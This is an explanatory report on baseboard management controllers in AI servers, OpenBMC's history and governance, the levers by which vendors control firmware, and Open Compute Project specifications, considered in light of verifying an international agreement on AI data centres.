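# OpenBMC: open-source management firmware and vendor control of AI servers

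## What does a baseboard management controller do, and how does a vendor keep control of it?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main circuit board. Administrators use it to monitor and operate the server remotely, and it works independently of the host (the server's main processors and the software on them). BMCs are standard in data centres, including those that train and run AI models. Each one runs its own firmware (software stored in a device's permanent memory), and most server vendors keep the source code private. OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project, is an open-source alternative. How much difference it makes depends on what a BMC can do to a server and how many separate means of control a vendor has over the BMC.

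### A second computer inside the server

A BMC has the parts of any computer: a specialised chip, working memory, permanent storage and sensors, with a form of Linux as the operating system (Lambert, 2016). The chips have become more powerful as BMCs have taken on more work. The AST2700, which the Taiwanese company ASPEED (2024) said would enter mass production in 2025, has a four-core 64-bit processor and two smaller processors beside it. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) traced how a BMC chip connects to the rest of a widely used Supermicro server board. On that board, the BMC's firmware and the host's boot firmware are stored in separate flash chips (memory that keeps its contents without power). One network socket serves the BMC alone, and the BMC can share a second one with the host. The host's operating system can also send the BMC commands through an internal link.

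All of this works even when the host is not running. A server that is off but plugged in still supplies standby power to its BMC, so the BMC stays on the network and can start the rest of the machine on request. In guidance quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describe firmware that starts as soon as the server receives power and has access to all of the server's resources.

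On the DGX B300, a current AI server, for example, an administrator who logs in through a web browser can switch the server on or off, cut and restore its power, or force a reset, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. The same login opens a remote console, which works like a monitor and keyboard plugged into the front of the machine, as NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B200* explains for a sister model. The administrator can also install firmware, create accounts, read the temperatures and the identity of every GPU, and view, download or in some cases erase the event logs. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes further controls over the server's maximum power consumption, the order in which it tries its boot devices, and virtual media, which make a disc image on the network appear to the server as a disc in a drive. Someone in another building can use virtual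 media and the boot order together to replace the host's entire operating system.

Wiping the host's disks and reinstalling all its software, however, writes nothing to the BMC's flash chip. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Regenscheid (2017) pointed out that a user can replace the operating system completely and leave the hardware and firmware beneath it intact. A clean installation is the usual remedy for a buyer who distrusts the software that came with a server, but it doesn't replace the firmware on the BMC, the component with the widest access to the machine. Security software on the host is little help either. NSA (2023) warned that an intruder in BMC firmware could control a server remotely while bypassing such tools.

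An AI data centre contains many of these controllers, in servers and in other equipment, which according to ASPEED now includes switches, storage and power supplies. Lenovo's *Management options* describes an AI rack in which each compute tray has a host BMC and each switch tray connecting the GPUs also has a BMC. These controllers, their firmware and the networks between them make up the management plane. NVIDIA's *Security* recommends a dedicated, firewalled network for it, which blocks outsiders but does not protect against firmware that was already untrustworthy on delivery. Administrators manage many servers through these networks, so one stolen login or bad firmware file can affect a whole site.

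### Redfish and IPMI

Administrators send commands to a BMC through one of two public standards. The older one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), underlies products that vendors sell under their own names, such as Dell's DRAC and HP's iLO, according to Caltech's *IPMI Information*. Its promoters (Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel) announced in Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) that they planned no further updates, and they gave Redfish as an example of a more modern interface. Redfish sends commands as ordinary web requests, for example to read a temperature or restart the server. The industry association DMTF maintains it and published version 1.23.1 of the specification in January 2026, followed in April by a further release of its data definitions, according to DMTF's *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026). Products lag behind the specification.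 The DGX B300 follows version 1.7.0, with definitions from 2019, and also accepts IPMI. Some of its Redfish commands, including the one that enables virtual media, are vendors' private extensions. Both standards specify the form of a command but not the code that carries it out, so a server can comply fully with Redfish while its firmware stays secret.

### How devices check firmware

A firmware image is a file containing all the software written to a controller's flash memory. When an administrator updates a BMC, a new image overwrites the old one.

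A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file in a way that makes it practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters from a firmware image of any size. Two engineers can check whether they have the same image by comparing their hashes, without sending each other the file.

The maker of a firmware image signs it by calculating the image's hash and combining it with a secret signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to create a new one. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized AI system, list a certificate and a public-key file alongside a signed firmware bundle. A valid signature on such a bundle shows that the holder of the signing key approved it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware is harmless.

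Secure boot checks firmware each time a device starts and blocks any that lacks a valid signature. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the sequence for BlueField, which is a network processor rather than a BMC, though the same principle applies. The chip first runs its boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon at manufacture. The boot ROM reads a public key from outside the chip, calculates the key's hash and compares it with a hash that the manufacturer has burnt into fuses on the chip. If the two match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the first piece of loadable software. Each piece then checks the next. If any check fails, the device halts or enters a special state.

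The boot ROM in this sequence is a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume is correct because every other check starts from it. By Regenscheid's definition, nobody can detect a root of trust's misbehaviour, and the vendor who supplies it is responsible for its soundness. A root of trust can also be a separate chip. The DGX B300 has an external one for the BMC and another for the host's boot firmware. NVIDIA lists both among the components that an administrator can update, so part of what everyone has to trust is itself firmware that later releases can change.

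Attestation gives another party information about a device, whereas secure boot only stops the device from starting. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes a device that produces evidence about itself and a separate verifier that appraises it. For example, a server might send a signed list of the hashes of the firmware it started with, and the verifier would compare them with a list of approved hashes. NVIDIA's GB300 release notes include a file in CoRIM, a format for such reference values, so a verifier who relies on that file is trusting NVIDIA to say which hashes are correct.

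### Five levers of control

The owner of a server has real but limited authority over its firmware. Regenscheid distinguishes authorisation, which is permission to carry out an update, from authentication, which is proof that an image comes from the right source. Typically, the device's owner controls authorisation and its manufacturer controls authentication. In practice, the owner chooses which image to install and when, but only from those the manufacturer has signed.

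Behind that arrangement are five levers, and it is possible to remove one and leave the rest where they were.

| Lever | What its holder can do | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Keep others from reading how the firmware works | Publication of the code |
| Build | Put into the image something absent from the source | A build that others can repeat with an identical result |
| Signing key | Decide which images a device accepts | A key in the hands of the operator or of several parties |
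| Update channel | Decide who receives which image, and when | Another place to obtain images, or the means to make them |
| Chip | Fix the first code that runs and the first key it trusts | An open design, and a way to check the silicon against it |

The "vendor" with this control may be several companies. The research notes *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* describe BMCs as often the work of three or more firms, including a chipmaker, a firmware supplier, and the company whose brand is on the server. That last company may know less about the firmware than its customers assume.

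NVIDIA itself has had to examine BMC firmware without the source code. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers studied firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), a supplier whose product is widely used. They reverse-engineered an image taken from a device and found 18 vulnerabilities. A skilled team can evidently examine firmware without its source code, but the work is slow and the team can't be sure what it has missed. Encryption makes the work harder still. On the DGX B200, each class of firmware has its own encryption key, and an outsider who obtains only the encrypted file cannot start reading it.

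The build process turns source code into a firmware image. The result depends on the settings, tools and private additions the builder chooses, so a vendor could publish trustworthy source code and ship an image made from something else. NVIDIA's researchers advise operators to ask their vendors how they build, test and maintain BMC firmware, and to validate the answers where possible. An operator who cannot repeat the build has to rely on the vendor's account of it.

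The signing key lets a vendor block firmware it has not approved. NVIDIA's DGX B200 blocks the installation of unsigned and unverified images. In an early comment on OpenBMC, the same research notes on IPMI criticized Dell, HP, IBM and most other vendors for not letting owners install firmware the vendor had not signed. An owner could therefore have a complete, well-tested open-source image and no machine that would accept it. Regenscheid also warns that an attacker who stole a signing key could sign damaging firmware that devices would accept as genuine, and he asks manufacturers to plan for recovery from such a theft.

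The update channel also gives a vendor control, though this is easy to overlook because the channel looks like customer service. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, owners of a DGX B300 must download its firmware manually from the company's enterprise support portal, and they can update the GPU tray only as a whole, not by component. Whoever runs such a portal can withhold a security fix from a customer or stop supporting a product. If the portal identifies individual customers, its operator could also offer one of them a validly signed firmware image that differs from everyone else's.

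Finally, the vendor can keep control through the chip itself. If the chip's fuses hold the hash of the vendor's public key, the operator cannot substitute another key by changing software. The operator cannot change the boot ROM that way either, and someone would have to examine the silicon to confirm that it matches its published description. Open firmware runs on this hardware and depends on it as built.

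### Servers under an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to limit what their AI data centres may do, and let each other check. A BMC already collects much of what the inspecting state would want to know about the monitored state's servers: which GPUs a server contains, how much power it draws, when it restarted and what firmware it carries. An altered BMC could report any of this falsely, and even an unaltered one is occasionally wrong. NVIDIA warns that a DGX B300 can, in rare instances, report inaccurate firmware versions for its GPU tray while it is starting up, and tells administrators to query it again afterwards. An inspector who saw a wrong version number could not tell from the number alone whether the cause was such a fault or fraud.

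A hostile BMC could also change the machine under inspection. NSA's list of possible abuses includes manipulating data on attached storage and disabling both the host's secure boot and its Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and records of how the host started. The host would use these two mechanisms to prove its condition to an outsider. Attestation by the host's processor is not necessarily a substitute. Chen and Oswald found in 2023 that attestation for SGX, Intel's protected enclosure for sensitive programs, could not verify the state of the BMC, because the BMC keeps its firmware in a separate chip.

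The two states would have different concerns, depending on who controls the BMC. If the servers come from a company in the inspecting state, the monitored state has to consider that a signed update might switch off its data centres or copy data out of them. If they come from the monitored state's own industry, the inspecting state faces a BMC whose code, signing key and chip all belong to the party it is checking. Even with foreign servers, the monitored state's operator has the administrator's login and physical possession of the machines. Open firmware is attractive because both states could read the same source code. A joint audit, in which states examine the same firmware and each must be able to trust the result, would begin with that code. But if the monitored state alone held the signing key, it could approve a different firmware image after the inspectors left.

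## What is OpenBMC, and who runs it?

OpenBMC is a version of Linux for the management controllers in servers, network switches and storage equipment. The name covers several bodies of code. The OpenBMC project at the Linux Foundation maintains the main public version, which developers call upstream. Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies maintain their own copies, called forks, with changes that are sometimes public and sometimes private. An auditor would first have to find out which version a particular server runs.

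### Two projects with one name

Facebook (now Meta) began writing BMC firmware in 2014, because it could not get changes to a new network switch quickly enough. According to Facebook's *Birth of “OpenBMC”*, a hardware partner was supposed to write the BMC software for the switch, called Wedge, which connects the servers in a rack. New requirements kept appearing in the first months and caused delays. At a hackathon, four Facebook engineers wrote firmware within 24 hours that could accept a remote login, change the fan speed, switch on the main processor and blink some lights. Eight months later Facebook was using a finished version in production, and it published the code.

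Facebook's main complaint about closed firmware was dependence on the manufacturer. BMC software written for one generation of hardware could not be reused for the next, and the manufacturer stopped developing it once the hardware was finished. Facebook then had to wait for the manufacturer to fix any bug. By 2016 Facebook had extended its own firmware to servers and storage, and said it covered all the hardware in its data centres.

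IBM and the hosting company Rackspace worked on the same problems in 2015 and also called their code OpenBMC, as jessfraz recounts in *Opening up the baseboard management controller*. In March 2018 IBM gave its code to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft joined as supporters. Zemlin (2018), the foundation's director, explained why in *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation*: faults in a very large data centre are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and engineers who have the code can find them faster. He added that operators could choose their own security models and manage BMCs with ordinary Linux tools.

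These are all benefits to the operator. An inspecting state would instead want protection against the operator, which Zemlin did not give as a reason.

The shared project grew out of IBM's code, while Facebook's code stayed in its own repository. Jessfraz describes the two projects as having merged, which is true of the organisations but not of the code. Facebook engineers had to add support for their hardware to the shared code one board at a time. They started in September 2018 with a server called Tioga Pass, according to OpenBMC's *Introducing meta-facebook* (2018).

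### The licence and the people in charge

OpenBMC uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code without publishing their changes. The Linux kernel and boot loader in each firmware image use the stricter GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes the compiled software to offer the source code too. But a cloud company that builds firmware only for its own servers doesn't distribute it, so neither licence generally requires the company to publish any code.

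Two bodies run the project. The Technical Steering Committee guides it overall. The README in OpenBMC's code lists six committee members, from Google, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Arm and Intel. None of these companies is Chinese. The Technical Oversight Forum makes most technical decisions. It approves new parts of the code, supervises the maintainers of each part, and settles their disputes. The steering committee can override the forum.

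OpenBMC's published rules for the forum favour consensus. A proposal passes after eight days if at least three members vote for it and nobody votes against it or asks for a discussion. Contested proposals go to a meeting, where a proposal needs a majority and fails if two or more members vote against it.

Developers elect the forum, and they earn their votes by contributing code. OpenBMC's *TOF Membership and Voting* sets out a points system:

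- A change of ten or more lines earns three points, and a review with at least three suggestions earns one.
- A developer with 15 points in six months gets a vote.
- A developer with 100 points gets a vote that counts three times.

Developers can vote if they have made at least five substantial changes in half a year. The forum had seven members in early 2025, and normally no more than two may work for the same employer. Two members can block a proposal, so a company with two employees on the forum could block one alone, although under the rules members are supposed to represent the developers as a whole and not their employers.

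These rules apply regardless of nationality. Engineers from a government laboratory in either of two rival states could earn votes the same way Meta's engineers can, but they would need to keep contributing because the count restarts every six months.

### How a change gets into the code

A contributor, or the company they work for, first signs a licence agreement. OpenBMC instructs its maintainers not to accept the contributor's work until the signed agreement is on file. The contributor then submits the change to Gerrit, a public review website. Each repository has a file that names the expert reviewers for its code, and one of the repository's maintainers must approve the change before it becomes part of upstream.

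OpenBMC's contributing guide, last revised in 2023 in the version described here, asks contributors to explain in writing the purpose of every change and how they tested it. Contributors must give the name they commonly use. The code has to build from publicly available sources, and neither the code nor the explanation may refer to a company's internal documents. This last rule lets an outside auditor follow the reasoning behind a change without access to a private bug tracker.

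Automated tests also run on each change. The project's servers build a complete firmware image and boot it on a simulated BMC. If the contributor is not a member of the project, a reviewer looks at the code before starting the tests.

The public change history shows who wrote and approved each change. It is weaker evidence of independent checking than it may appear, because the guide does not require the author and the approving maintainer to work for different companies. Two states that relied on upstream review would be trusting the judgement of engineers at the companies that use the code, and an auditor might want to know which changes only one company had examined.

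Release numbers are a poor way to identify OpenBMC code. The project's change log shows that Patrick Williams of Meta deleted the documents describing the release process in May 2023, explaining that developers no longer followed it. Williams announced release 3.0, the first in more than a year, at a meeting on 19 May 2026, according to AMI's *Inside the Inaugural OpenBMC Meetup* (2026). But OpenBMC's home page was still announcing release 2.10 in September 2026. Auditors would be safer specifying the exact commit by its identifier, which the version-control system calculates for each recorded state of the code.

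### Layers and services

OpenBMC's developers build their firmware with Yocto, a set of tools for assembling a Linux system from source code. Yocto fetches and compiles each piece of software using instructions in a file called a recipe, and a group of recipes is called a layer. Facebook's original design had three kinds of layer: one for software common to all boards, one for the drivers for a particular BMC chip, and one for the settings and tools for a particular board. The shared project is arranged similarly, with separate layers for companies such as Meta and IBM.

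To make an image, an engineer downloads the code, chooses a board by name and runs a build command. Yocto then combines the layers for that board and compiles the boot loader, the Linux kernel and the management programs into one file. Two boards can therefore have different images even when engineers build both from the same commit. A company can also add a private layer to the public ones, so the finished image contains software that is missing from the public source.

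An owner cannot install OpenBMC on every server, even with the source code. According to the README, most of the supported machines are specialised servers belonging to companies with large data centres. Adding another board is difficult without the manufacturer's circuit diagrams, and reverse engineering risks damaging the hardware. Even on a supported board, the fans may run continuously at full speed, because fan control depends on the fans and the case as well as the board.

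Inside the image, many small programs, called services, each do a limited job, such as reading sensors or controlling fans. They exchange messages through D-Bus, a message system common on Linux computers. Each service registers objects on D-Bus, with properties that other services can read, and a directory service called ObjectMapper tracks which service holds which object (Singh 2026, *nvidia-pcm*).

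For example, a circuit board has a small memory chip containing its product name, manufacturer and serial number. One service reads that chip and publishes the details on D-Bus. Any other service that needs the serial number gets it from D-Bus instead of reading the chip. If the first service published a false number, every service that relied on it would repeat the error, including the one that handles administrators' requests over the network.

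This design helps auditors because each service is small enough to study separately. But it also makes it easy for a company to replace a public service with a private one. The rest of the system will work as before if the replacement uses the same D-Bus messages.

### Following a reset request

Following a single command shows how much code an audit has to cover. *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (Geissler, 2020) sets out a design for handling requests such as an administrator's command to restart a server that has stopped responding.

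1. The administrator's computer sends a Redfish command called `ComputerSystem.Reset` to the BMC, with the option `ForceRestart`.
2. The BMC's web server, bmcweb, receives the command and translates it into a D-Bus request, `Host.Transition.ForceWarmReboot`.
3. A second service, the state manager, receives the request. It keeps track of whether the BMC, the server's main power supply (the "chassis", in OpenBMC's terms) and the host are on or off.
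4. The state manager asks systemd, the program that starts and stops services on Linux, to run the group of services responsible for this kind of restart.
5. Those services act on the board's electrical signals. In the IPMI standard, a hard reset is a pulse on the system's reset signal.

The host restarts without warning, and its power stays on throughout. Before Geissler's proposal, OpenBMC could restart a host only by cutting and restoring its power as well. Other options of the same Redfish command take different routes:

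| Redfish option | Request on D-Bus | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `GracefulRestart` | `Host.GracefulWarmReboot` | The host receives notice and restarts with the power on |
| `ForceRestart` | `Host.ForceWarmReboot` | The host restarts without notice with the power on |
| `PowerCycle`, host running | `Host.Reboot` | The host shuts down, loses power, regains it and starts |
| `PowerCycle`, host off | `Chassis.PowerCycle` | The power goes off and on, and the host stays off |
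| `ForceOff` | `Chassis.Off` | The power goes off immediately |

The older IPMI standard has a "hard reset" command that goes through a different service but leads to the same D-Bus request as `ForceRestart`. An auditor who studied only the Redfish server would miss this path.

The route a command takes can also differ between boards. Some use x86-power-control instead of the standard state manager. When Geissler wrote, `ForceRestart` on those boards triggered a chassis reset instead of a host reset. Two servers running OpenBMC can therefore carry out the same command with different programs, so an audit of one doesn't automatically cover the other.

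### Who uses it, and how much of their code is public

Most of the recent figures on OpenBMC's use come from AMI's account of the May 2026 meeting, an invitation-only event that AMI and Meta organised at Meta's campus in California. AMI is a firmware company that sells products based on OpenBMC, so it has a commercial interest in showing that many companies use OpenBMC and need help with it. But its account attributes the main claims to named engineers from the companies concerned.

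**Meta** deploys firmware directly from upstream's main branch every week, according to Williams, who leads its OpenBMC team. This gives the firmware little time to diverge from upstream. Much of Meta's hardware-specific code is also public. In April 2026, a listing on Google's code server showed directories for 13 hardware designs in Meta's section of the shared code, including Catalina, Minerva and Yosemite 5. Meta could still add private layers when it builds its images, and only comparing the public code with an image from one of its servers would show whether it does.

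Meta's older code is also public, under the Apache licence. The repository, Facebook's *OpenBMC*, contains 17,522 commits and supports a range of switches, servers and storage systems, from the original Wedge to a storage platform called Grand Canyon. The Tioga Pass server appears in both this repository and the shared project, so saying that a Meta server runs OpenBMC is ambiguous unless the repository is named.

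**Google** calls its version gBMC. Its interest in OpenBMC began with Zaius, a server it designed with Rackspace, according to slides from Google (2018). At the time, its engineers were still trying to match the features of the simpler microcontrollers they already used. They planned for the BMC to manage every component of a machine and to cut off the host's access if it detected a threat.

Google now publishes a good deal of gBMC. Its *meta-gbmc-staging* contains additions that are not yet ready for upstream. It also has a public fork of bmcweb, the web server in the reset example, with a plugin system for machine-specific features. Some of the fork's storage features came from a contractor, Code Construct, which was to submit them upstream.

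Google's published code is harder to follow than upstream's. In the June 2026 change log, Google described some changes only as "Internal change". Outsiders can compare the code before and after such a change, but they have to work out its purpose. Google's *phosphor-state-manager* includes a patch that distinguishes a deliberate restart of the BMC from a crash, a distinction that might well matter to an inspector. Google also sent the patch to upstream for review. The description in Google's own copy includes links to a bug report and test results on Google's internal systems, and upstream's rules forbid such links. Publishing gBMC also does not establish that Google's servers run exactly the published version.

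**Microsoft** deploys millions of servers and other machines, most with at least one BMC, across hundreds of hardware platforms, according to Thirupathaiah Annapureddy and Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft, who spoke at the May meeting. These figures cover the whole fleet, not just machines running OpenBMC. Larijani and Maity (2018) reported in *Project Olympus OpenBMC* that Microsoft had adopted the software about 18 months earlier for low-volume hardware and had shipped it on three platforms.

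Microsoft operates hundreds of platforms, but its public contribution of hardware-specific code looks small and gives outsiders little to examine. In a contributor's copy of the shared code, OpenBMC's *meta-microsoft* directory contains only one board design, which AMI supplied. Microsoft engineers may well have contributed to the common services, and the company has a seat on the steering committee.

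The shared project began with code from **IBM**. IBM's section of that code, which OpenBMC describes as support for the BMC firmware in IBM's POWER servers, was still public in June 2026. IBM sells these servers to customers, so it has to offer them the source code for the kernel and boot loader, unlike a cloud company that keeps its servers. The Apache licence would allow IBM to keep other changes private.

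**NVIDIA** has its own distribution, NVBMC, which matters more for AI servers than most other distributions do. Singh, an engineer at the company, describes its production deployment as proprietary. NVIDIA has published one component, nvidia-pcm, under the Apache licence. It identifies which variant of a product the BMC is running on. Previously, two servers that shared at least 90% of their hardware could need separate firmware images because they differed in GPU count or cooling. With nvidia-pcm, one image contains a settings file for each variant, and a new variant needs only another file of about 30 lines.

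When the BMC starts, the program reads the product name or other identity data from the hardware and uses the first settings file that matches. Fewer images would mean less work for an auditor, but the auditor could no longer tell from an image's hash alone which settings a server was using. Someone who altered the identity data on the memory chip might make the BMC select different settings from the same approved image. Singh considers it reasonable to trust that chip in ordinary business servers, but advises reconsidering if physical attacks are a concern. They would be a concern under an AI agreement, because the monitored state holds the servers.

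At the May meeting, Ed Tanous of NVIDIA said that a single GB200 rack has about 60 different OpenBMC "implementations". It is unclear from AMI's summary whether he meant 60 distinct builds or 60 controllers running a smaller number of builds. The second seems more likely, because a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, and a tray can have more than one BMC. The difference matters to an inspector, because examining, say, five builds and then checking hashes on 60 controllers would be much easier than examining 60 builds.

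OpenBMC also has users outside this group, such as the internet company Cloudflare, which uses it to manage its global fleet of servers. Cloudflare's *Is this thing on?* reports that access to the source code allowed its engineers to fix faults in how servers started, which is the benefit OpenBMC's founders had in mind.

### Forks and commercial versions

OpenBMC has more than 15 active forks, according to Williams, and chipmakers or hardware partners maintain most of them. They release new versions at different intervals. Meta can install new firmware every week because it operates its own servers, but a company that sells hardware to others cannot keep up that pace.

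Companies may also maintain forks to keep new products secret, since a chipmaker that submits code for an unannounced chip reveals something about it. Tanous asked companies to share their development plans months before they submit code, which suggests that upstream developers often learn of such work late. Annapureddy and Phadke complained that fragmentation is a burden at Microsoft's scale, where engineers need to deploy security fixes quickly across many kinds of hardware. A server running a fork doesn't get an upstream fix until the fork's maintainer adopts it.

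AMI offers its own distribution as a remedy. The company sold closed firmware for 35 years, including the kind of BMC software that NVIDIA's researchers had to reverse-engineer, and turned to open source about five years ago. Its current BMC product, MegaRAC OneTree, is a commercial version of OpenBMC. AMI's *Announcing MegaRAC OneTree Version 3.0* reports 97 contributions to the OpenBMC community.

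In April 2026 AMI also launched an open-source version, MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition, under the same licence as OpenBMC (AMI, 2026). It supports IPMI and virtual media more extensively than upstream OpenBMC does, and includes newer protocols for communication between the BMC and other components. AMI distributes it through the marketplace of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. AMI said in October 2025 that it keeps its community code synchronised with the Linux Foundation's and adds support for hardware that the Open Compute Project has accepted.

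A common distribution would give engineers and auditors fewer versions to examine if chipmakers adopted it in place of their own. Otherwise, AMI's version would be one more fork. Zachary Bobroff, AMI's chief product officer, acknowledged at the meeting that the company had not got everything right at the start of its move to open source. The distinction between the two products also matters to buyers, because the Community Edition's open licence does not make the commercial version's additions public.

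### Chinese open firmware

China has its own open BMC firmware project, openUBMC, which is associated with Huawei. Its public website offers software downloads, installation guides and a marketplace, and special interest groups divide the project's work. openUBMC's *2509 release* announced a page of contribution statistics for individuals and for organisations that have signed its contributor agreement, along with updates to the user guide and online help pages for BMC Studio, one of the project's tools. The similar name does not show that openUBMC shares code with OpenBMC, and auditors would have to compare the two before applying conclusions about one to the other.

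H3C, a Chinese server maker, reportedly uses a derivative of OpenBMC, but its position is less clear. The Apache licence would allow H3C to keep its changes private, so it could have a derivative without publishing any code. Even if its firmware does descend from OpenBMC, that would not show how much of the original code remains. If a monitored state's servers used firmware from H3C or Huawei, an inspecting state would need the source code of that firmware. Its experts' knowledge of upstream OpenBMC would help only with the parts the firmware shares with it.

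## What do the Open Compute Project specifications add?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a non-profit association that publishes specifications and designs for data-centre equipment. Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded it in 2011 to apply the methods of open-source software to hardware (Open Compute Project, *Platform Security Overview*, 2021). A record 15,000 people reportedly attended its October 2026 summit, where Intel, AMD and NVIDIA presented equipment for AI data centres (Martin, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*, 2026).

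OCP also once supported OpenBMC's development. According to *Hardware Management*, a set of slides by Carter, then OCP's chief technology officer, the organization wound down that support after the code moved to the Linux Foundation but kept working on management interfaces and hardware security. The two projects therefore deal with different parts of a vendor's control. OpenBMC provides source code, while OCP's specifications cover the card that carries the BMC, the chip that checks its firmware, and the evidence a vendor gives about firmware that outsiders cannot read.

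### How OCP adopts a specification

A company or group of companies writes a draft and presents it to the relevant OCP project, such as hardware management or security. If the project's leaders approve the draft, it goes to OCP's Steering Committee, and a majority of the representatives must vote for it. The contributors then wait through a 30-day opt-out period, or waive it, and OCP's staff publish the specification, according to Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute*. Contributors keep their intellectual property, but the licences let anyone use and modify the work without a fee, under Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024).

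Published specifications are voluntary, even for the companies that wrote them. Most of the pressure on vendors to comply comes from large customers, who can refuse to buy equipment that doesn't. OCP also awards labels, including "OCP Accepted" for products that comply fully with an approved specification and have public design files, according to the Open Compute Project's *Contribution Agreements*.

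Public design files don't necessarily include firmware. In October 2026 NVIDIA contributed the rack and compute tray designs for Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI systems. According to *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026), the accompanying specification, MGX 1.2, covers such things as liquid cooling, power supply and the connections within a rack. A company could publish all of this and still keep the code on its BMCs secret.

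### DC-SCM: a replaceable card for the BMC

Server makers have traditionally put the BMC on the motherboard. The Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) specification, now at version 2.1, moves it to a separate card together with the server's security chips. According to Antmicro (2025), a hardware design company, the specification sets the card's electrical and mechanical standard. A typical card, made by Flex (2025), carries an ASPEED BMC chip, a second ASPEED chip as the root of trust, and a Trusted Platform Module.

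Several companies sell compatible hardware:

- Flex has cards for versions 2.0 and 2.1. The newer one comes with OpenBMC by default, and Flex offers to qualify other management software for it.
- AIC, a server maker, has a version 2.1 card with ASPEED's newer AST2700 chip and firmware based on OpenBMC from a company called Insyde.
- Supermicro supports DC-SCM on a motherboard for NVIDIA's Grace processor, according to Supermicro's *G1SMH*.
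- Lenovo includes instructions for removing and installing the card in Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement*.

Operators can also design their own cards. Cloudflare (2023) developed one with Lenovo for its next generation of servers and published the specification through OCP as Project Argus. Antmicro has gone further and published a complete open-source design.

DC-SCM weakens the vendor's control through the BMC chip, and potentially through the signing key. The owner cannot change a vendor's key in a BMC's fuses, but can replace the card that holds the BMC with one that accepts a different key. On a conventional motherboard, the owner would have to replace the motherboard or the server.

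However, a card that fits the connector won't necessarily work, because the BMC's firmware must also match the motherboard's fans, sensors and power controls. Since version 2.0, the specification has included a way to carry many control signals over a shared high-speed link, and engineers can reprogram the chips at each end to suit a particular server. Antmicro (2026) reports that customers frequently want to adapt its card to their own server platforms. AIC supplies its card with one particular motherboard. Supermicro's Grace motherboard also has a large programmable chip of its own, which remains when someone replaces the card.

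AI servers have used replaceable BMCs for some time. The hardware review site ServeTheHome found the BMC on a removable module in servers built to NVIDIA's MGX architecture. At NVIDIA's 2024 conference, the server maker Gigabyte showed an alternative module with an Axiado chip that could run OpenBMC.

Under an AI agreement, two states could in principle choose one card design, examine it thoroughly and install it in every monitored server. Inspectors could take a few cards away for laboratory tests without removing any GPUs. But because the cards are easy to replace, a monitored state could cheat by swapping an approved card for a different one after the inspectors left. To guard against this, the states would need seals or a way to verify each card's identity.

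### Redfish profiles

Redfish, the current standard for commands to a BMC, leaves many features optional, so two servers can comply with it and still support different commands. A Redfish profile lists the features that a particular kind of equipment must support, in a format that test software can read, so a buyer can check a server against it automatically. OCP's hardware management project works on common interfaces and minimum capabilities for servers, storage, network equipment and data-centre facilities, according to the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management*.

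Profiles make it easier for an operator to change suppliers, because the same management software can work with several vendors' servers. They could also help an inspecting state collect the same readings from every site. But they don't weaken any of the five levers. Like Redfish itself, they cover only the form of a server's responses, so a server that reported false temperatures could pass the tests.

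OCP's management work now extends from single servers to whole racks. In April 2026 AMI was developing a rack manager that would control a rack's servers, power, cooling and networking from one place. It was based partly on an OCP initiative called OpenRMC-DM. An auditor would have to examine a rack manager as well as the BMCs under it, since the manager could send commands to all of them.

### Requirements for secure boot, attestation and recovery

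OCP's security project began with separate documents on each subject. *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022) matched them to the three functions in NIST's firmware guidelines: protecting against unauthorised changes, detecting changes, and recovering from them.

The main rules in the Open Compute Project's secure boot document require that no changeable code be able to undermine the check on firmware, and that the device compare firmware with a reference protected by hardware. These rules are sensible against intruders, but they also make a vendor's control harder to remove if the protected reference is the vendor's own key.

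For detection, the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) describes how a server checks the devices inside it. The server identifies the devices present and requests measurements from each one, such as hashes of its firmware. It then verifies the device's certificate and its signature on the measurements, and either accepts the device or takes another action, such as isolating it. The BMC can do these checks if the operator trusts it enough, or it can pass the signed measurements to a computer outside the server.

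The certificates in this scheme normally lead back to the manufacturer, which gives each device its identity in a secure facility. The device's owner can add a second set of certificates or replace the manufacturer's, and so recognise its own equipment without always relying on the manufacturer. But an inspecting state would gain little from the owner's certificates, because under an agreement the owner may be the party it is inspecting. A foreign inspector would also need proof of the result when a server checks its own components. OCP's 2021 overview left the server's report to an outside party beyond the scope of its security work.

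OCP drew its requirements together in January 2026 in S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) version 1.0, which Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets out. Hummel describes them as practical rules for vendors to follow in spirit and not as exact specifications. Several of them affect who controls a server:

| Subject | Requirement | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The vendor must sign all production firmware. A second signature from the customer is only "preferable" | The vendor keeps its veto over firmware, and the customer may or may not get one |
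| Record of signatures | A public log of what the vendor has signed is also only preferable | A log could expose a special image made for one customer |
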